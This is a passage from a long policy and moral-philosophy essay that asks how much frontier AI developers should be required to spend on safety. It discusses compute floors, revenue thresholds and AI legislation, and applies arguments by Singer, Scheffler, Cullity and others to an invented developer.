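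How much the European code's 20 business days would delay a release depends on when the testing happens. If a developer that releases a new model every 17 weeks did four weeks of testing after all other work had finished, its cycle would grow to 21 weeks, nearly a quarter longer, however little the testing cost. If it tested earlier versions while training continued, it might lose only a few days. Krishnan's objection is therefore strongest against rules that make a company stop and wait.

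Neither writer measured a delay. Alexander relied on the impressions of a few people at AI companies, and Krishnan on an analogy with a different industry. Both may also overstate what the laws add, because the leading developers already did much of the work voluntarily. According to the findings in SB 53, the major developers had made safety frameworks an industry practice before the act required them.

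### Congress and the White House

Federal legislation was unsettled at the start of December 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Her new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. It would override state AI laws only if they are less strict. A state could then probably keep a rule requiring developers to spend a set share on safety, as California state senator Josh Becker proposes.

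Anthropic's draft bill and the senators' duty of care, as press reports describe them, also don't specify what share of its resources a developer must devote to safety. Bills that haven't passed will lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate by Lau and colleagues' count. Their new leaders promised more oversight of AI companies but had not agreed on its form.

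On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It is voluntary and does not specify how much compute should go to safety.

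### A third of the research budget

In *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (October 2023), the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, with more than twenty colleagues, called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least one third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They repeated the call in the journal *Science* in May 2024. It was an appeal rather than a draft law. Taxpayers would have paid part of the cost through the public funders, and "ethical use" covers more than preventing catastrophes.

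A third of the research and development budget would cost the invented developer almost the same as the quarter of compute that the AI Futures Project suggests. A third of its $6.0bn budget is $2.0bn, which is $1.5bn more than it spends on safety now. A quarter of its compute would cost an extra $1.6bn a year. Complying with the current state laws costs much less. If compliance took 1 percent of the company's $4.0bn of compute for capability research, it would cost $40m.

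### Two floors for compute

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a proposal that would require AI developers to devote at least 25 percent of their compute to safety. They could do this through their own safety research or by donating compute to safety nonprofits. They would also have to reserve at least 70 percent for running models for outside customers, leaving no more than 5 percent for capability research. The group is confident that slowing capability research in this way would be right once AI systems can do all of a company's software engineering, which its members' median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. Its members disagree about whether to begin sooner.

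The table applies both floors to the invented developer's year and to Anthropic's first half of 2026. Anthropic's current figures are based on its accounts and the estimate that 6 percent of its research compute goes to safety. They count free users as outside customers.

| Compute, $ billion | Invented developer now | With both floors | Anthropic now, roughly | With both floors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
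| Outside customers | 3.6 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 6.3 |
| Safety research | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Capability research and other uses | 4.0 | 0.4 | 5.6 | 0.4 |

Both companies would lose at least nine tenths of their compute for capability research. More than half of that compute would go to customers, many of whom would pay for it, so revenue might well rise. A sacrifice threshold based only on revenue would therefore leave out the developer's main loss, which is slower progress towards its next model.

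The package is meant to slow progress. The AI Futures Project assumes that spillover from safety research would advance capabilities as much as giving capabilities research another 5 percent of compute. The invented developer would then have the equivalent of $0.8bn of compute for capabilities, a fifth of the present amount. If the pace of research grows with the square root of compute, as in the earlier example, it would fall to about 45 percent of its present level (√0.2). Without spillover, it would fall to about 32 percent.

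The group suggests starting the safety floor at about 5 percent, much lower than 25 percent. At that level, the floor would do little harm if companies in effect used all the required compute for capability research. Regulators would raise it once it seemed to be producing safety progress without too much capability progress, which they could judge partly from results that companies would have to publish. The group also wants the government and companies to try out a minimum of roughly 5 to 20 percent before any emergency. A 5 percent floor would not be a heavy burden, since the invented developer already gives that much and Anthropic appears to come close.

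The proposal is presented as tentative and was worked out in less than a week. It expects most research to mix safety with capability, which makes the floor hard to police, and raises the concern that the publication rule would lead companies to keep their best methods out of safety experiments. It also argues that a fixed percentage slows progress at the wrong time, because most of the extra time comes while models are still fairly weak. That time would be worth more later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help with the safety research.

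For these reasons they would rather rely on their ceiling on risk. Outside assessors with the same kind of access as employees would judge whether each company stays below it. A company could then choose a safer but less efficient design, or withdraw a model that misbehaved, instead of only slowing down. They admit that this needs competent assessors who can resist pressure from companies, and a government that won't use risk estimates to punish firms it dislikes. Requiring a share of compute is a cruder approach, but compliance is easier to check.

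The paper's illustrative ceiling of a 1 percent risk of AI takeover per company each month already includes a kind of limit on sacrifice, though for the country rather than the company. The paper supposes that AI development at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible takeover, and suggests that regulation could reduce this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies that each ran a 1 percent risk every month would reach roughly that total in a year and a half. The paper itself calls the ceiling enormously high, since American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours. The ceiling is based on an estimate of how far the country could reduce the risk without losing its lead, not on the risk the public would accept.

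### Moving resources once a danger appears

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes to wait for evidence before anyone moves resources away from automating AI research, in which AI systems increasingly do the work of building their successors. The government would first specify which kinds of automated research could cause severe harm and set a threshold for them. If a company crossed the threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and skilled staff to serving customers, developing new applications, or researching ways to make models safer or help society withstand attacks and accidents.

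The Institute for Progress does not give a percentage for this shift. Developers below the threshold would not have to move any resources. For those above it, the size of the shift would depend on how much of their research was dangerous and how strong the incentives were. Under the plan, any policy adopted now should impose little cost, or bring other clear benefits, even if the dangers turn out to be unlikely, and it should not put more cautious companies at a disadvantage. Public money would pay for some of the preparation, including at least $84m a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that would write guidelines on managing rapid gains in capability. The institute leaves open how best to divide the resources that companies would move, and whether the government should try to influence the division.

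## The moral case for a limit on sacrifice

Legislators have drafted reporting duties and revenue and compute thresholds without settling how much a developer should have to sacrifice for safety. Moral philosophers have argued about a similar problem since the early 1970s, mostly by asking how much money comfortable people must give to save strangers from hunger and disease. Their arguments concern individuals who could help others, so they need adjusting before they apply to a company that builds AI.

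### Singer's principle

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) wrote about the refugees of East Bengal, at least nine million people left destitute by poverty, a cyclone and a civil war. He proposed two versions of a principle. The strong version requires anyone who can prevent something bad to do so unless they would have to sacrifice something of comparable moral importance. The weak version requires anyone who can prevent something very bad to do so if they would sacrifice nothing morally significant. Both versions require someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond to wade in, since muddy clothes are morally insignificant compared with the child's death.

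A rule requiring a quarter of compute to go to safety would cost the invented developer an extra $1.6bn a year. Under the weak form, the company could refuse by pointing to any morally significant loss the rule would cause, such as layoffs or a delay to medical uses of its models. Under the strong form, it would have to show that this loss is about as bad as the harm the safety research would prevent.

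The strong form of Singer's principle requires people to keep giving until another gift would cause them as much suffering as it relieves. The weak form can also require large sacrifices, because it applies again after every gift. No single cinema ticket has moral significance, so someone who gives up each one in turn to save a life may never see a film again. Singer thinks that acting on even the weak form would fundamentally change society. In his view, the duty to help doesn't depend on how far away the victims are, or on how many other people could help them and don't.

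Singer therefore concludes that people have a duty to give to famine relief, and that they act wrongly if they spend the money on fashionable clothes instead. He considers an objection from Henry Sidgwick and Urmson that if a moral code requires too much, people will ignore even its basic rules. Singer replies that what people consider too much depends on what others around them do. Where a rich man who gives 5 percent of his income is considered very generous, a proposal to give half sounds absurd. The same effect may explain part of the resistance to a 25 percent compute floor, since Anthropic's safety work uses about 6 percent of its research compute. Current practice is therefore weak evidence that 25 percent is too much, although Singer's point doesn't show that 25 percent is right.

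### Extra weight for one's own interests

Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) offers a way to limit such duties. He uses "consequentialism" to mean the view that everyone must always bring about the best available outcome, counting all people's interests equally. Scheffler would always allow people to do this but wouldn't always require it. Under his "agent-centred prerogative", each person may give their own interests some multiple, M, of the weight they give anyone else's.

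Write c for what a sacrifice would cost the agent and B for what other people lose if he doesn't make it. He may decline when

M × c ≥ B

and must make the sacrifice when B is larger than that. Dividing by M gives a duty to act when c < B/M. Except in an exact tie, this is the benefit-linked limit c ≤ k × B with k equal to 1/M, so an M of 5 corresponds to a k of 0.2. Scheffler calls the mathematical precision artificial and means the formula only as a rough guide.

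The table shows what the invented developer would have to do about the extra $1.6bn under three values of M and under a sacrifice threshold of a tenth of its revenue.

| Expected harm averted | M = 1 | M = 5 | M = 10 | Threshold of $1bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | may decline | may decline | may decline | may decline |
| $10bn | must spend | must spend | may decline | may decline |
| $100bn | must spend | must spend | must spend | may decline |

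A higher M raises the stakes at which the duty begins, but under any benefit-linked limit the duty still applies once the stakes are large enough. Only the threshold excuses the company in every row. To keep the $1.6bn when $100bn of expected harm is at stake, the company would need an M of at least 62.5. But with M that high, it could also refuse a $10m safeguard that would avert $600m of harm. Noggle (2009), in *Give Till It Hurts?*, illustrates the problem with guitar lessons. Suppose lessons cost $5,000 and learning the guitar matters a quarter as much to someone as his eyesight. The same money could treat 2,500 people for trachoma, which causes blindness and costs less than $2 to treat early. He may take the lessons only if M is at least 10,000. But with that M, he could also refuse to spend a dollar on water to put out a small fire that would otherwise ruin a stranger's $10,000 car.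 Noggle doubts that any single value of M gives acceptable answers in both cases.

M doesn't have to be constant. *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997) sketches a prerogative with no fixed proportion between costs and reasons. For a developer, M might be 2 for the first 5 percent of revenue and 100 for anything beyond 20 percent. The company would then have to adopt cheap safeguards even for modest benefits, but ruinous ones only for enormous benefits. As long as M is finite, a big enough danger could still require any sacrifice. A sacrifice threshold is the extreme case, in which M becomes infinite once costs reach T.

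In a footnote, Scheffler leaves open whether some sacrifices are so great that morality can never require them, whatever is at stake for others. He rejects a cruder arrangement that he calls a protected zone, in which a person must do what is best overall half of the time and may do anything at all the other half. One of his objections is that a sadist could use the free half for cruelty. A developer that gave 25 percent of its compute to safety and claimed the right to do anything with the other 75 percent would be asking for a protected zone. Meeting the quota wouldn't entitle it to do dangerous things with the rest.

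### Each requirement alone, or the total

Giving extra weight to one's own interests also does not stop small demands from accumulating. Cullity (2009), in *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition*, points out that even someone who heavily favours their own interests should accept a duty to prevent a catastrophe for another person when this requires only a trivial sacrifice. If enough people need such help, the trivial sacrifices add up to an extreme one.

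In *The Moral Demands of Affluence* (2004), Cullity distinguished two ways of deciding when a person has done enough. Under an iterative approach, the giver considers only whether the next sacrifice is too large, as if each further person in need were the first. Under an aggregative approach, the giver considers everything they have sacrificed so far. Koltonski, in *But I've Got My Own Life to Live*, quotes Cullity's statement of the Extreme Demand, which Cullity takes to be the result of the iterative approach. It requires people to keep giving until there is nobody left to save, or until their share of the cost of saving one more life is large enough by itself to excuse them. The price of a book or a dinner is never that large, so they would have almost nothing left for their own lives.

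Safety requirements can build up in the same way. Suppose that legislators add thirty requirements over several years, each of which costs the invented developer $0.1bn a year and averts $0.5bn of expected harm. With M at 4, the company must accept every one, because 4 × $0.1bn is less than $0.5bn. It ends up spending $3bn a year. Assessing the requirements together doesn't help, because they avert $15bn of expected harm in total and the ratio is still five to one. Relief from the accumulated burden would require a rule that treats total cost separately from benefit, as a sacrifice threshold does.

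Cullity finds the same pattern in duties to respect other people's freedom, which resemble regulation more than duties to give money away do. It seems reasonable to accept a minor restriction if it spares someone else a severe one. Nobody should drive at top speed through busy streets, for example. But exhaust fumes also greatly restrict people who are hypersensitive to them, and people who hate crowds stay indoors to avoid them. Someone who accepted every small restriction that would greatly free somebody else would have little freedom left. A developer could likewise find each new test and approval reasonable and still end up unable to release anything.

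Cullity made a strong case for the iterative approach before rejecting it. As Koltonski recounts, Cullity argued that the reason to save someone is that the person needs help, and that what the rescuer has done for other people doesn't change this. Someone injured because a developer left out a safeguard would hardly be satisfied to hear that it had paid for thirty other safeguards. But famine relief helps different people each time, whereas many AI safety measures protect the same public. The people who would benefit from the thirty-first measure have already benefited from the first thirty, so the developer has already done something for them. That makes a running total easier to defend for a developer than for a donor.

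Cullity's own argument for a limit starts from the help people owe each other. In Koltonski's example, a musician needs the subway fare to reach an audition, and a passer-by ought to pay it. If so, a career in music can't be wrong, because nobody has a duty to help others do wrong. But the Extreme Demand implies that it is wrong, since the musician could devote that time to saving lives. Cullity concludes that people may follow a policy that leaves room for their own friendships and projects. He suggests that if he met people in mortal danger everywhere he went, he might spend his mornings saving them and his afternoons on his own life. According to the abstract of *Requirement* (2004), a chapter of his book, the resulting view is not puritanical but still rules out some personal spending.

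Brand-Ballard, in a review of *The Moral Demands of Affluence*, doubts that the Extreme Demand undermines ordinary duties to help. Suppose someone drops a bag of diamonds in a river, and she owns some of them but stole the rest. Her interest in her own diamonds is still a reason to retrieve the bag, even if the theft is a stronger reason not to. Similarly, a musician's hopes could be a reason to help her even if she ought, on balance, to be living differently. If Brand-Ballard is right, the duty to pay the subway fare doesn't prove that the musician's choice of career is permissible, and Cullity needs another argument for his limit.

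### Emergencies after the limit

Noggle objects to any cap on total sacrifice. He imagines Alice, who has already sacrificed as much as the cap allows and then sees a child drowning in a shallow pond. Under the cap, she has no duty to save the child, even though doing so would only muddy her clothes. The same problem could arise for a developer. Suppose the invented developer reaches a $2bn cap in October, and in November its staff discover that its newest model gives out instructions for a chemical weapon. A $1m change would fix the problem, but the developer would not be required to make it.

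Brad Hooker, a philosopher who defends a cap, admits that it can sound mean to say one has done one's part. He accepts this because he sees no other way to keep morality from becoming outrageously demanding. According to Noggle, Cullity answers that a rescuer can save a child and deduct the cost of her ruined trousers from next month's donation. Noggle replies that some people have no further donations to make, such as someone who has given away a whole inheritance or worked for Médecins Sans Frontières for twenty years.

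Cullity's answer works better for a company with an annual threshold. The company could make the $1m change immediately and count the cost towards the next year's threshold. Large unexpected costs would be harder to handle, since a $3bn repair would use up the next year's $2bn threshold and half of the following year's.

Noggle would drop the cap and treat helping others as an imperfect duty, a duty to adopt an aim without a fixed rule about when to act on it. He compares it to restoring an old house. The owner doesn't have to work on the house every free weekend, but if she has the time and money and never does any work, people will doubt that she cares about restoring it. On this view, a developer could sometimes turn down a worthwhile safety measure, but not routinely. Auditors might be able to judge a company's record by this standard, but it would not help legislators choose a percentage,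 and a company couldn't be sure in advance how much was enough.

### Reasons for a limit, and who pays for it

The philosopher Shelly Kagan holds that an intuition without a good rationale can't support a philosophical position, so defenders of a limit need to do more than say that a sacrifice seems too great. Scheffler appeals to personal integrity. He thinks it suffers if people may pursue their own projects only in proportion to the projects' value from an impartial point of view. Cullity appeals to the goods that people have a duty to help one another obtain. Kagan also objects that Scheffler's prerogative, which lets people favor their own projects, would let them harm others for their own gain. This objection matters more for companies that create a danger than for bystanders.

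Both rationales concern how a person lives, and a company has no friendships or inner life to protect. Its investors and employees do, but a limit on what the company spends protects them only indirectly. If safety rules halved the value of a developer, an investor with 1 percent of her savings in it would lose 0.5 percent of her savings. Employees who lost their jobs would suffer more, although a developer that shifts compute to safety research still needs researchers. Some engineers may regard building AI as their life's work, and integrity might require that they be able to do it, but not that they do it as fast as possible. The moral arguments therefore support a limit on what individuals lose better than they support a limit set as a share of the company's revenue.

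Sobel raises a deeper objection in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* (2007). He imagines that Joe has two healthy kidneys and that Sally will die unless she gets one of them. Many people think that a morality which requires Joe to give up a kidney asks too much of him. But a morality that lets him keep it leaves Sally to die, which is a larger loss. According to *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism*, Joe would have a slightly lower standard of living for good, while Sally would lose her life. Anyone who objects only to Joe's loss must already believe that the costs morality requires people to bear matter more than the costs it allows people to suffer. Sobel argues that this belief, which he doesn't claim is false, needs a separate defence because the size of Joe's loss can't justify it.

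Suppose that the extra $1.6bn from the invented developer would avert $10bn of expected harm, and that a sacrifice threshold excuses the company from spending it. The company saves $1.6bn and the public bears the $10bn. Measured by cost alone, the threshold places a larger burden on the public than the mandate would place on the company. A developer that calls the mandate too demanding has to explain why its own loss should count for more than the public's.

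Sobel rejects the answer that people need some time off from a duty to help strangers that never lets up, because those who don't get help have no time off from hunger or disease either. He also discusses a more promising answer from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who connects moral obligation with what people can reasonably demand of each other and blame each other for, much as Urmson treats duty as a debt that others can claim. On Darwall's account, Joe may do nothing blameworthy by keeping his kidney, even though Sally's loss is greater. Sobel thinks this is compatible with his own view, since the limit would then depend on a conclusion about blame and not on the size of the cost. In a later article, *Understanding the Demandingness Objection*, he reaffirms his position and says that anyone who raises the objection must explain which costs are especially demanding. So to establish a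 threshold, a developer has to show both that safety is expensive and that nobody could fairly blame it for stopping there.

Promises weaken a developer's case further. Sobel notes that people can't make lots of promises and then complain that morality is demanding because it requires them to keep their word. Scheffler similarly suggests that someone who makes a promise to another person ordinarily gives up the right to put his own interests ahead of that person's. If OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power for safety created a duty, the company couldn't escape it by arguing that it would otherwise have owed less.

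Koltonski accepts that people are entitled to room for their own lives, but he doesn't think this entitlement reduces their duty to help. He argues that if there is so much desperate need that the duty takes over someone's life, the duty may still be real, but she too may be a victim of the institutions responsible for the need. A developer could make a similar complaint if governments had neglected public safety research and left companies to pay for it. It might then have a good claim to public funding, but its duty to the public would be no smaller in the meantime.

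### From personal duty to the powers of the state

A state may require more than a developer morally owes, so a limit on the developer's moral duty need not limit what the law can require. A developer might still object that a safety mandate takes away revenue that belongs to it. In *The Myth of Ownership*, Murphy and Nagel (2002) reject the corresponding objection to taxes. They argue that the law creates property rights and that the tax system is a central part of that law, so income before tax has no moral significance of its own. According to *The Myth of Pretax Income*, a review of the book, they think that asking how to share the tax burden fairly presumes that the distribution of income before tax was just. They would ask instead whether the whole system of economic institutions produces just results.

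*Property Wrongs* (2003), a hostile review in Reason, summarises Murphy and Nagel's premise as being that modern affluence and security would be impossible without government services such as the protection of private property. AI developers depend on similar services. Courts enforce their contracts, and company law protects shareholders from liability for the companies' debts. Murphy and Nagel wrote about taxes, but their argument extends naturally to safety regulation, which is also part of the law under which companies earn their income.

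Two identical developers in different countries might each earn $10bn a year and have to spend $2bn of it on safety. In the first country, a new law introduced this duty where there had been no safety duties before. In the second, the right to sell frontier models has always come with it. The companies have the same accounts, but only the first seems to have sacrificed a fifth of its revenue. Setting a threshold by measuring sacrifice against income without regulation means treating the first country's old law as the natural starting point, and Murphy and Nagel argue that no such starting point exists.

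Sobel quotes Nagel's related remark that possible winners and possible losers are in the same position if sacrifice is measured against the available alternatives instead of the status quo. A developer under a new mandate loses money compared with the current rules, but without the mandate, people exposed to its models lose safety compared with the rules they could have had. Counting only the developer's loss gives today's profits and today's level of danger a special status that needs defending.

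*Morals and Markets*, another review of the book, argues that Murphy and Nagel's concept of property opens the way to a state that pursues good consequences without any restraint from its citizens' moral rights. If the law can define property in any way at all, it is hard to see what would be wrong with a law that took all $10bn. *On The Right to Private Property and Entitlement to One's Income* accepts that people have no right to their pretax income, but denies that this follows from the claim that property isn't a natural right. On this account, the conclusion is plausible because nobody can say what the fruits of a person's labour are without legal and social norms for bargaining and pricing. Murphy (2005), in *Author's response to the commentators*, allows that values such as liberty and responsibility bear on distributive justice, but denies that they make pretax income a proper baseline.

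The best reply to the baseline argument is that rights that rest on convention can still bind the state. Promises also depend on a social practice, yet breaking one can wrong somebody. Likewise, a developer that has bought chips and hired staff under the existing law has some claim against the state upsetting its plans without good reason. The rights most likely to restrain a state absolutely, such as the right not to be enslaved, belong to people, and a compute floor doesn't violate them. A developer's claim is mainly to fair notice and enough time to adjust, so it counts more against sudden changes than large ones. A floor that rose from 5 to 25 percent over several years might respect that claim better than one that rose from 5 to 10 percent overnight.

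## Whether the limit protects a company that creates the risk

The moral arguments for a limit on sacrifice start with someone who could help strangers but didn't put them in danger. A frontier developer is in a different position when its own models would cause the harm. Its safety spending is then more like a trucking company's spending on brakes than a donation to famine relief. A trucking company can't justify sending out a truck with bad brakes by pointing out that it has already spent a tenth of its revenue on safety that year.

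The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* distinguishes the objection that consequentialism demands too much from the objection that it permits too much, because it allows someone to kill one innocent person to save two. A developer that wants a cap on its safety spending is objecting that regulation demands too much, but the people its models endanger could object that the cap permits too much.

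### Harming and failing to help

Scheffler's prerogative lets people multiply their own interests by up to M when weighing them against other people's losses. Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, points out that this formula counts the size of those losses but not who causes them. Most people believe that nobody has to pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. But an M high enough to let someone keep the $10,000 also lets him kill a rich uncle to inherit the same sum. If M is low enough that he may not kill his uncle, he must also pay to save the stranger.

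The same problem arises for the invented developer, which a 25 percent compute floor would cost an extra $1.6bn. If M is 5, it may keep that money as long as the expected harm to others is no more than $8bn. The formula allows this whether the harm would come from another company's model or the developer's own, though many people would accept it in the first case and few in the second. A sacrifice threshold makes the problem worse, because it excuses the company once the sacrifice passes the threshold, however much harm its own model would do.

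In an essay added to a later edition of his book, Scheffler replies to Kagan that people usually have to give up much less to avoid doing harm than to prevent it. Preventing deaths from starvation in distant countries is expensive, for example, while not mailing poisoned food there costs nothing. The two sums of $10,000 aren't equal sacrifices either. Killing for the uncle's money would bring fear, shame and a risk of prison, so a potential killer may be better off without it. One objection is that this would let a psychopath kill, since he would feel no shame. Scheffler answers that some of the penalties aren't psychological, and that killing without qualms may still be bad for the killer.

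This part of the reply is less reassuring when the agent is a company. A company feels no horror at what it has done, and although its employees may, each of them made only a small part of the decision. The remaining penalties are mostly legal and commercial, such as damages and lost customers. These only work if courts and customers can trace the harm to the company, and a large enough catastrophe might leave nobody to bring a lawsuit.

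Scheffler also argues that everyone else would be far worse off in a world where people routinely killed to advance their own projects than in one where they merely kept their money. He admits that these consequences follow from a general practice and not from any single killing, so they may support a rule against harming better than they support a judgment about each act. This is less of a weakness when the argument is applied to regulation, because regulation consists of rules.

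His other suggestion is a "no-harm" prerogative, which would let people favour their own interests only if doing so doesn't harm others. The exception for harm is hard to justify. If people may favour their own projects because they naturally care about them more than an impartial observer would, that reason seems to apply equally when the projects do harm. Scheffler gives some practical reasons for the exception. People can learn and obey a ban on harming more easily than a duty to prevent harm, and the ban fits ordinary ideas about who is responsible for what. He thinks these reasons have considerable force but doesn't claim that they are conclusive. They apply well to AI, since an inspector can more easily check whether a developer has tested its own model than whether it has done enough for the world.

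Most people think that duties not to harm others can require much greater sacrifices than duties to help them. In Sobel's example, Joe may refuse to give up a kidney to save Sally's life, but Sally must die rather than take it by force. One explanation is that Joe's claim over his own body holds even when someone else badly needs part of it. Another is that people can usually avoid harming others by doing nothing, and a developer can do this by not releasing its model.

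A developer that releases a model without a safeguard can cause harm, rather than merely fail to prevent it. Its position is similar to that of a surgeon who doesn't sterilise her instruments. She harms the patient she infects, because her omission is part of an operation she chose to perform. The comparison is weaker when a criminal misuses the model, because the criminal's own choice comes between the release and the harm. Even then, the developer supplied the means, like a shop that sells explosives without asking what they are for, so it has a stronger reason to take precautions than a bystander would.

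Even very undemanding accounts of morality would forbid creating the worst of these dangers. Kagan criticises the philosopher David Heyd for seeming to limit moral requirements to the minimum that society needs to survive. Kagan objects that this standard would let someone refuse to save a life even when saving it required no sacrifice, since society survives such refusals. But society might not survive a catastrophe caused by AI, so Heyd's standard would still require a developer to avoid causing one.

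### Which risks the duty covers

Most releases will probably cause no catastrophe, just as most car journeys injure nobody. If the duty not to harm ruled out every action with some chance of killing someone, nobody would be allowed to drive. So a duty that applies almost regardless of how much it demands can't forbid every risk, and we still have to decide which risks a developer may impose.

In *Radiation Protection and Moral Theory*, Sumner argues that a risk isn't acceptable just because it is tiny for each person. His example is radioactive pollution, which a British government document from 1993 said posed a "vanishingly small" yearly risk to individuals around the world. Sumner compares this to a gunman in London who has vowed to kill one person at random. Each Londoner faces odds of several million to one, but the police should obviously stop him. The same reasoning applies to a model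 with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. With a little over eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is about 8,000.

A more promising approach gives everyone a right against exposure to risk, but the right gives way when the risk is part of a fair system that benefits the person exposed. Driving passes this test reasonably well, because most pedestrians also travel by car or buy goods that arrive by truck. Philosophers disagree about what such a right would protect. John Oberdiek's *Towards a Right Against Risking* (2009), cited in Steigleder's *Risk and Rights*, argues that a risk can wrong someone even if no accident happens, because it takes away options that would otherwise have been safe.

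Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, proposes identifying who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who decides about it, and then looking for troubling combinations of these roles. Frontier AI raises more concern under this analysis than driving does. A typical driver has all three roles. So do a developer's executives, although their share of the benefits may run to billions of dollars. Someone who has never used AI is exposed to the risk but had no say in the decision, and she benefits only if the technology brings her cheaper medicine or some other gain.

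The fair-system test sets the limit by what the exposed people gain and lose, which makes it closer to a benefit-linked limit than to a sacrifice threshold. It doesn't require a developer to remove every risk whatever the cost. A speed limit of five miles an hour would save lives but leave most people, including most pedestrians, worse off. However, a motorist who can't afford new brakes has to leave the car at home, even if the repair costs more than a tenth of her income. A developer that can't afford to make its model acceptably safe has no better claim to release it.

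Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe nearly as precisely as that of a road accident. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, explains why the level of proof required should depend on the stakes. Someone who has carefully checked a revolver may say he knows it isn't loaded. If another person then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can reasonably refuse. Hansson thinks it would be neither rational nor morally defensible to ignore every early sign of danger that falls short of scientific proof. A developer's duty to take care can therefore begin before anyone has proved that its model is dangerous.

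The duty also doesn't depend on being able to identify the victims. Hansson imagines three chemicals, each of which causes five extra cancers among a thousand people. The first causes a liver cancer that hardly anyone gets otherwise, so doctors can identify the victims. The second raises the number of leukaemia cases from 10 to 15, so statisticians can detect the effect but can't say which patients the chemical made ill. The third raises lung cancer cases from 100 to 105, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The suffering is the same in all three cases. A model that made fraud or poisoning slightly more common could resemble the third chemical, and its developer might never learn of the harm.

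### Building with too little safety

A developer can avoid endangering anyone by not building frontier models, and few people would call that wrong. But in some cases it is permissible to do none of a job and wrong to do only half of it, so the freedom not to build does not show that a developer may build with only some of the safety precautions.

The best-known case comes from Joe Horton's article *The All or Nothing Problem* (2017). Two children are in mortal danger, and a passer-by can save one by sacrificing her arms, save both by making the same sacrifice, or do nothing. It seems permissible for her to do nothing, because losing both arms is a terrible sacrifice, but wrong to save only one child, because saving the other would require no further sacrifice. McMahan, in *The Ethics of Giving* (2018), quotes a similar, earlier case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which someone can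 save either one or both of a stranger's arms by making the same great sacrifice.

Horton noticed that if doing nothing is permissible and saving one child is wrong, it seems to follow that the passer-by ought to save neither child rather than save only one, which is absurd. His solution is that she may save neither if she isn't willing to lose her arms. But if she is willing to lose them to save one child, she no longer has her only excuse for not saving both, so she ought to save both. If she still won't, she should at least save one.

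Pummer (2019) raises two objections to this solution in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*. First, it implies that making a sacrifice to help others is never supererogatory (beyond what duty requires), because anyone who makes the sacrifice must have been willing to make it and was therefore required to. Second, it requires less of selfish people. If two people walk away and only one was willing to lose her arms, only she has acted wrongly. Applied to AI, Horton's view would mean that a developer that sincerely offers a fifth of its compute for safety is required to do more than a rival that never offered any, which would give companies a reason not to become generous.

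Pummer's own solution is a conditional permission. Saving only one child is wrong, but if the passer-by isn't going to save both, she is permitted to save one, which is much better than saving none. He contrasts this with a case in which someone can say something nice, say something nasty or stay silent. If the speaker isn't going to say something nice, he ought to stay silent, because a nasty remark is worse than silence.

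Whether releasing a model with weak safeguards is like saving one child or like the nasty remark depends on the model's overall effect. A developer might be able to release a model with thorough safeguards, release it with weak ones, or not release it. If the model with weak safeguards would do more harm than good, a developer that won't pay for thorough ones ought not to release it. If it would do far more good than harm, releasing it is still wrong when the developer has no good excuse for leaving out the thorough safeguards. But Pummer's reasoning gives some support to permitting the release when the alternative is no model at all.

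The comparison with the children is limited because saving the second child requires no extra sacrifice from the passer-by, whereas more safety usually does require one from a developer. The article applies most directly to how a developer uses what it has already decided to give. Gordon-Solmon (2020) argues that the prerogative in Horton's case protects only the rescuer's arms, so once she sacrifices them she has a duty to save both people. Likewise, if the invented developer gives $0.4bn of compute to safety and could spend it on either of two research projects, it has no excuse for choosing the one that prevents half as much harm. A sacrifice threshold could limit how much the company owes, but wouldn't entitle it to waste that amount.

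When thorough safety costs extra, the argument needs another step. According to a review of Pummer's later book, *The Rules of Rescue*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that the rescuer has a strong enough "permitting reason" to do nothing, but not to save the smaller number. A developer that leaves out a $3bn safeguard can at least cite the cost. But it could also withhold the model, so the cost is a much better excuse for not releasing the model than for releasing it without the safeguard.

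### If careful developers stay out

Developers answer that if a careful company doesn't build frontier models, less careful companies will build them anyway, and the world will be in more danger than if the careful company had built them too.

Suppose that if the hypothetical developer does not compete, its rivals have a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in the next year. If it competes with modest safeguards, its example and its influence on customers and regulators cut the rivals' risk to 4.2 percent, but its own models add 0.5 percentage points. The total risk is then lower, at 4.7 percent, ignoring the small chance of two catastrophes. If it spends another $1.6bn on safety, its own models add only 0.1 points, and the total falls to 4.3 percent.

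On these figures, the argument about rivals supports competing over abstaining, but it doesn't justify keeping the $1.6bn. It would justify that only if spending the money weakened the company so much that its rivals' risk rose from 4.2 to more than 4.6 percent. That could happen, but the company would need evidence, because anyone who wants to skip a safeguard has an incentive to believe it. The company is also a poor judge of whether its rivals are less careful, since they can make the same claim about it.

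Suppose the company will compete but won't spend the $1.6bn. Scheffler discusses a similar case in which a man called Edward has three options. The first harms nobody but has the worst overall results, the second has better results but requires him to harm someone, and the third has the best results but demands an extraordinary sacrifice. Under a no-harm prerogative, Edward may choose the first or third but not the second, even though the second is better overall than the first. On this view, the developer may stay out or build with full safeguards, but it may not compete with only modest safeguards.

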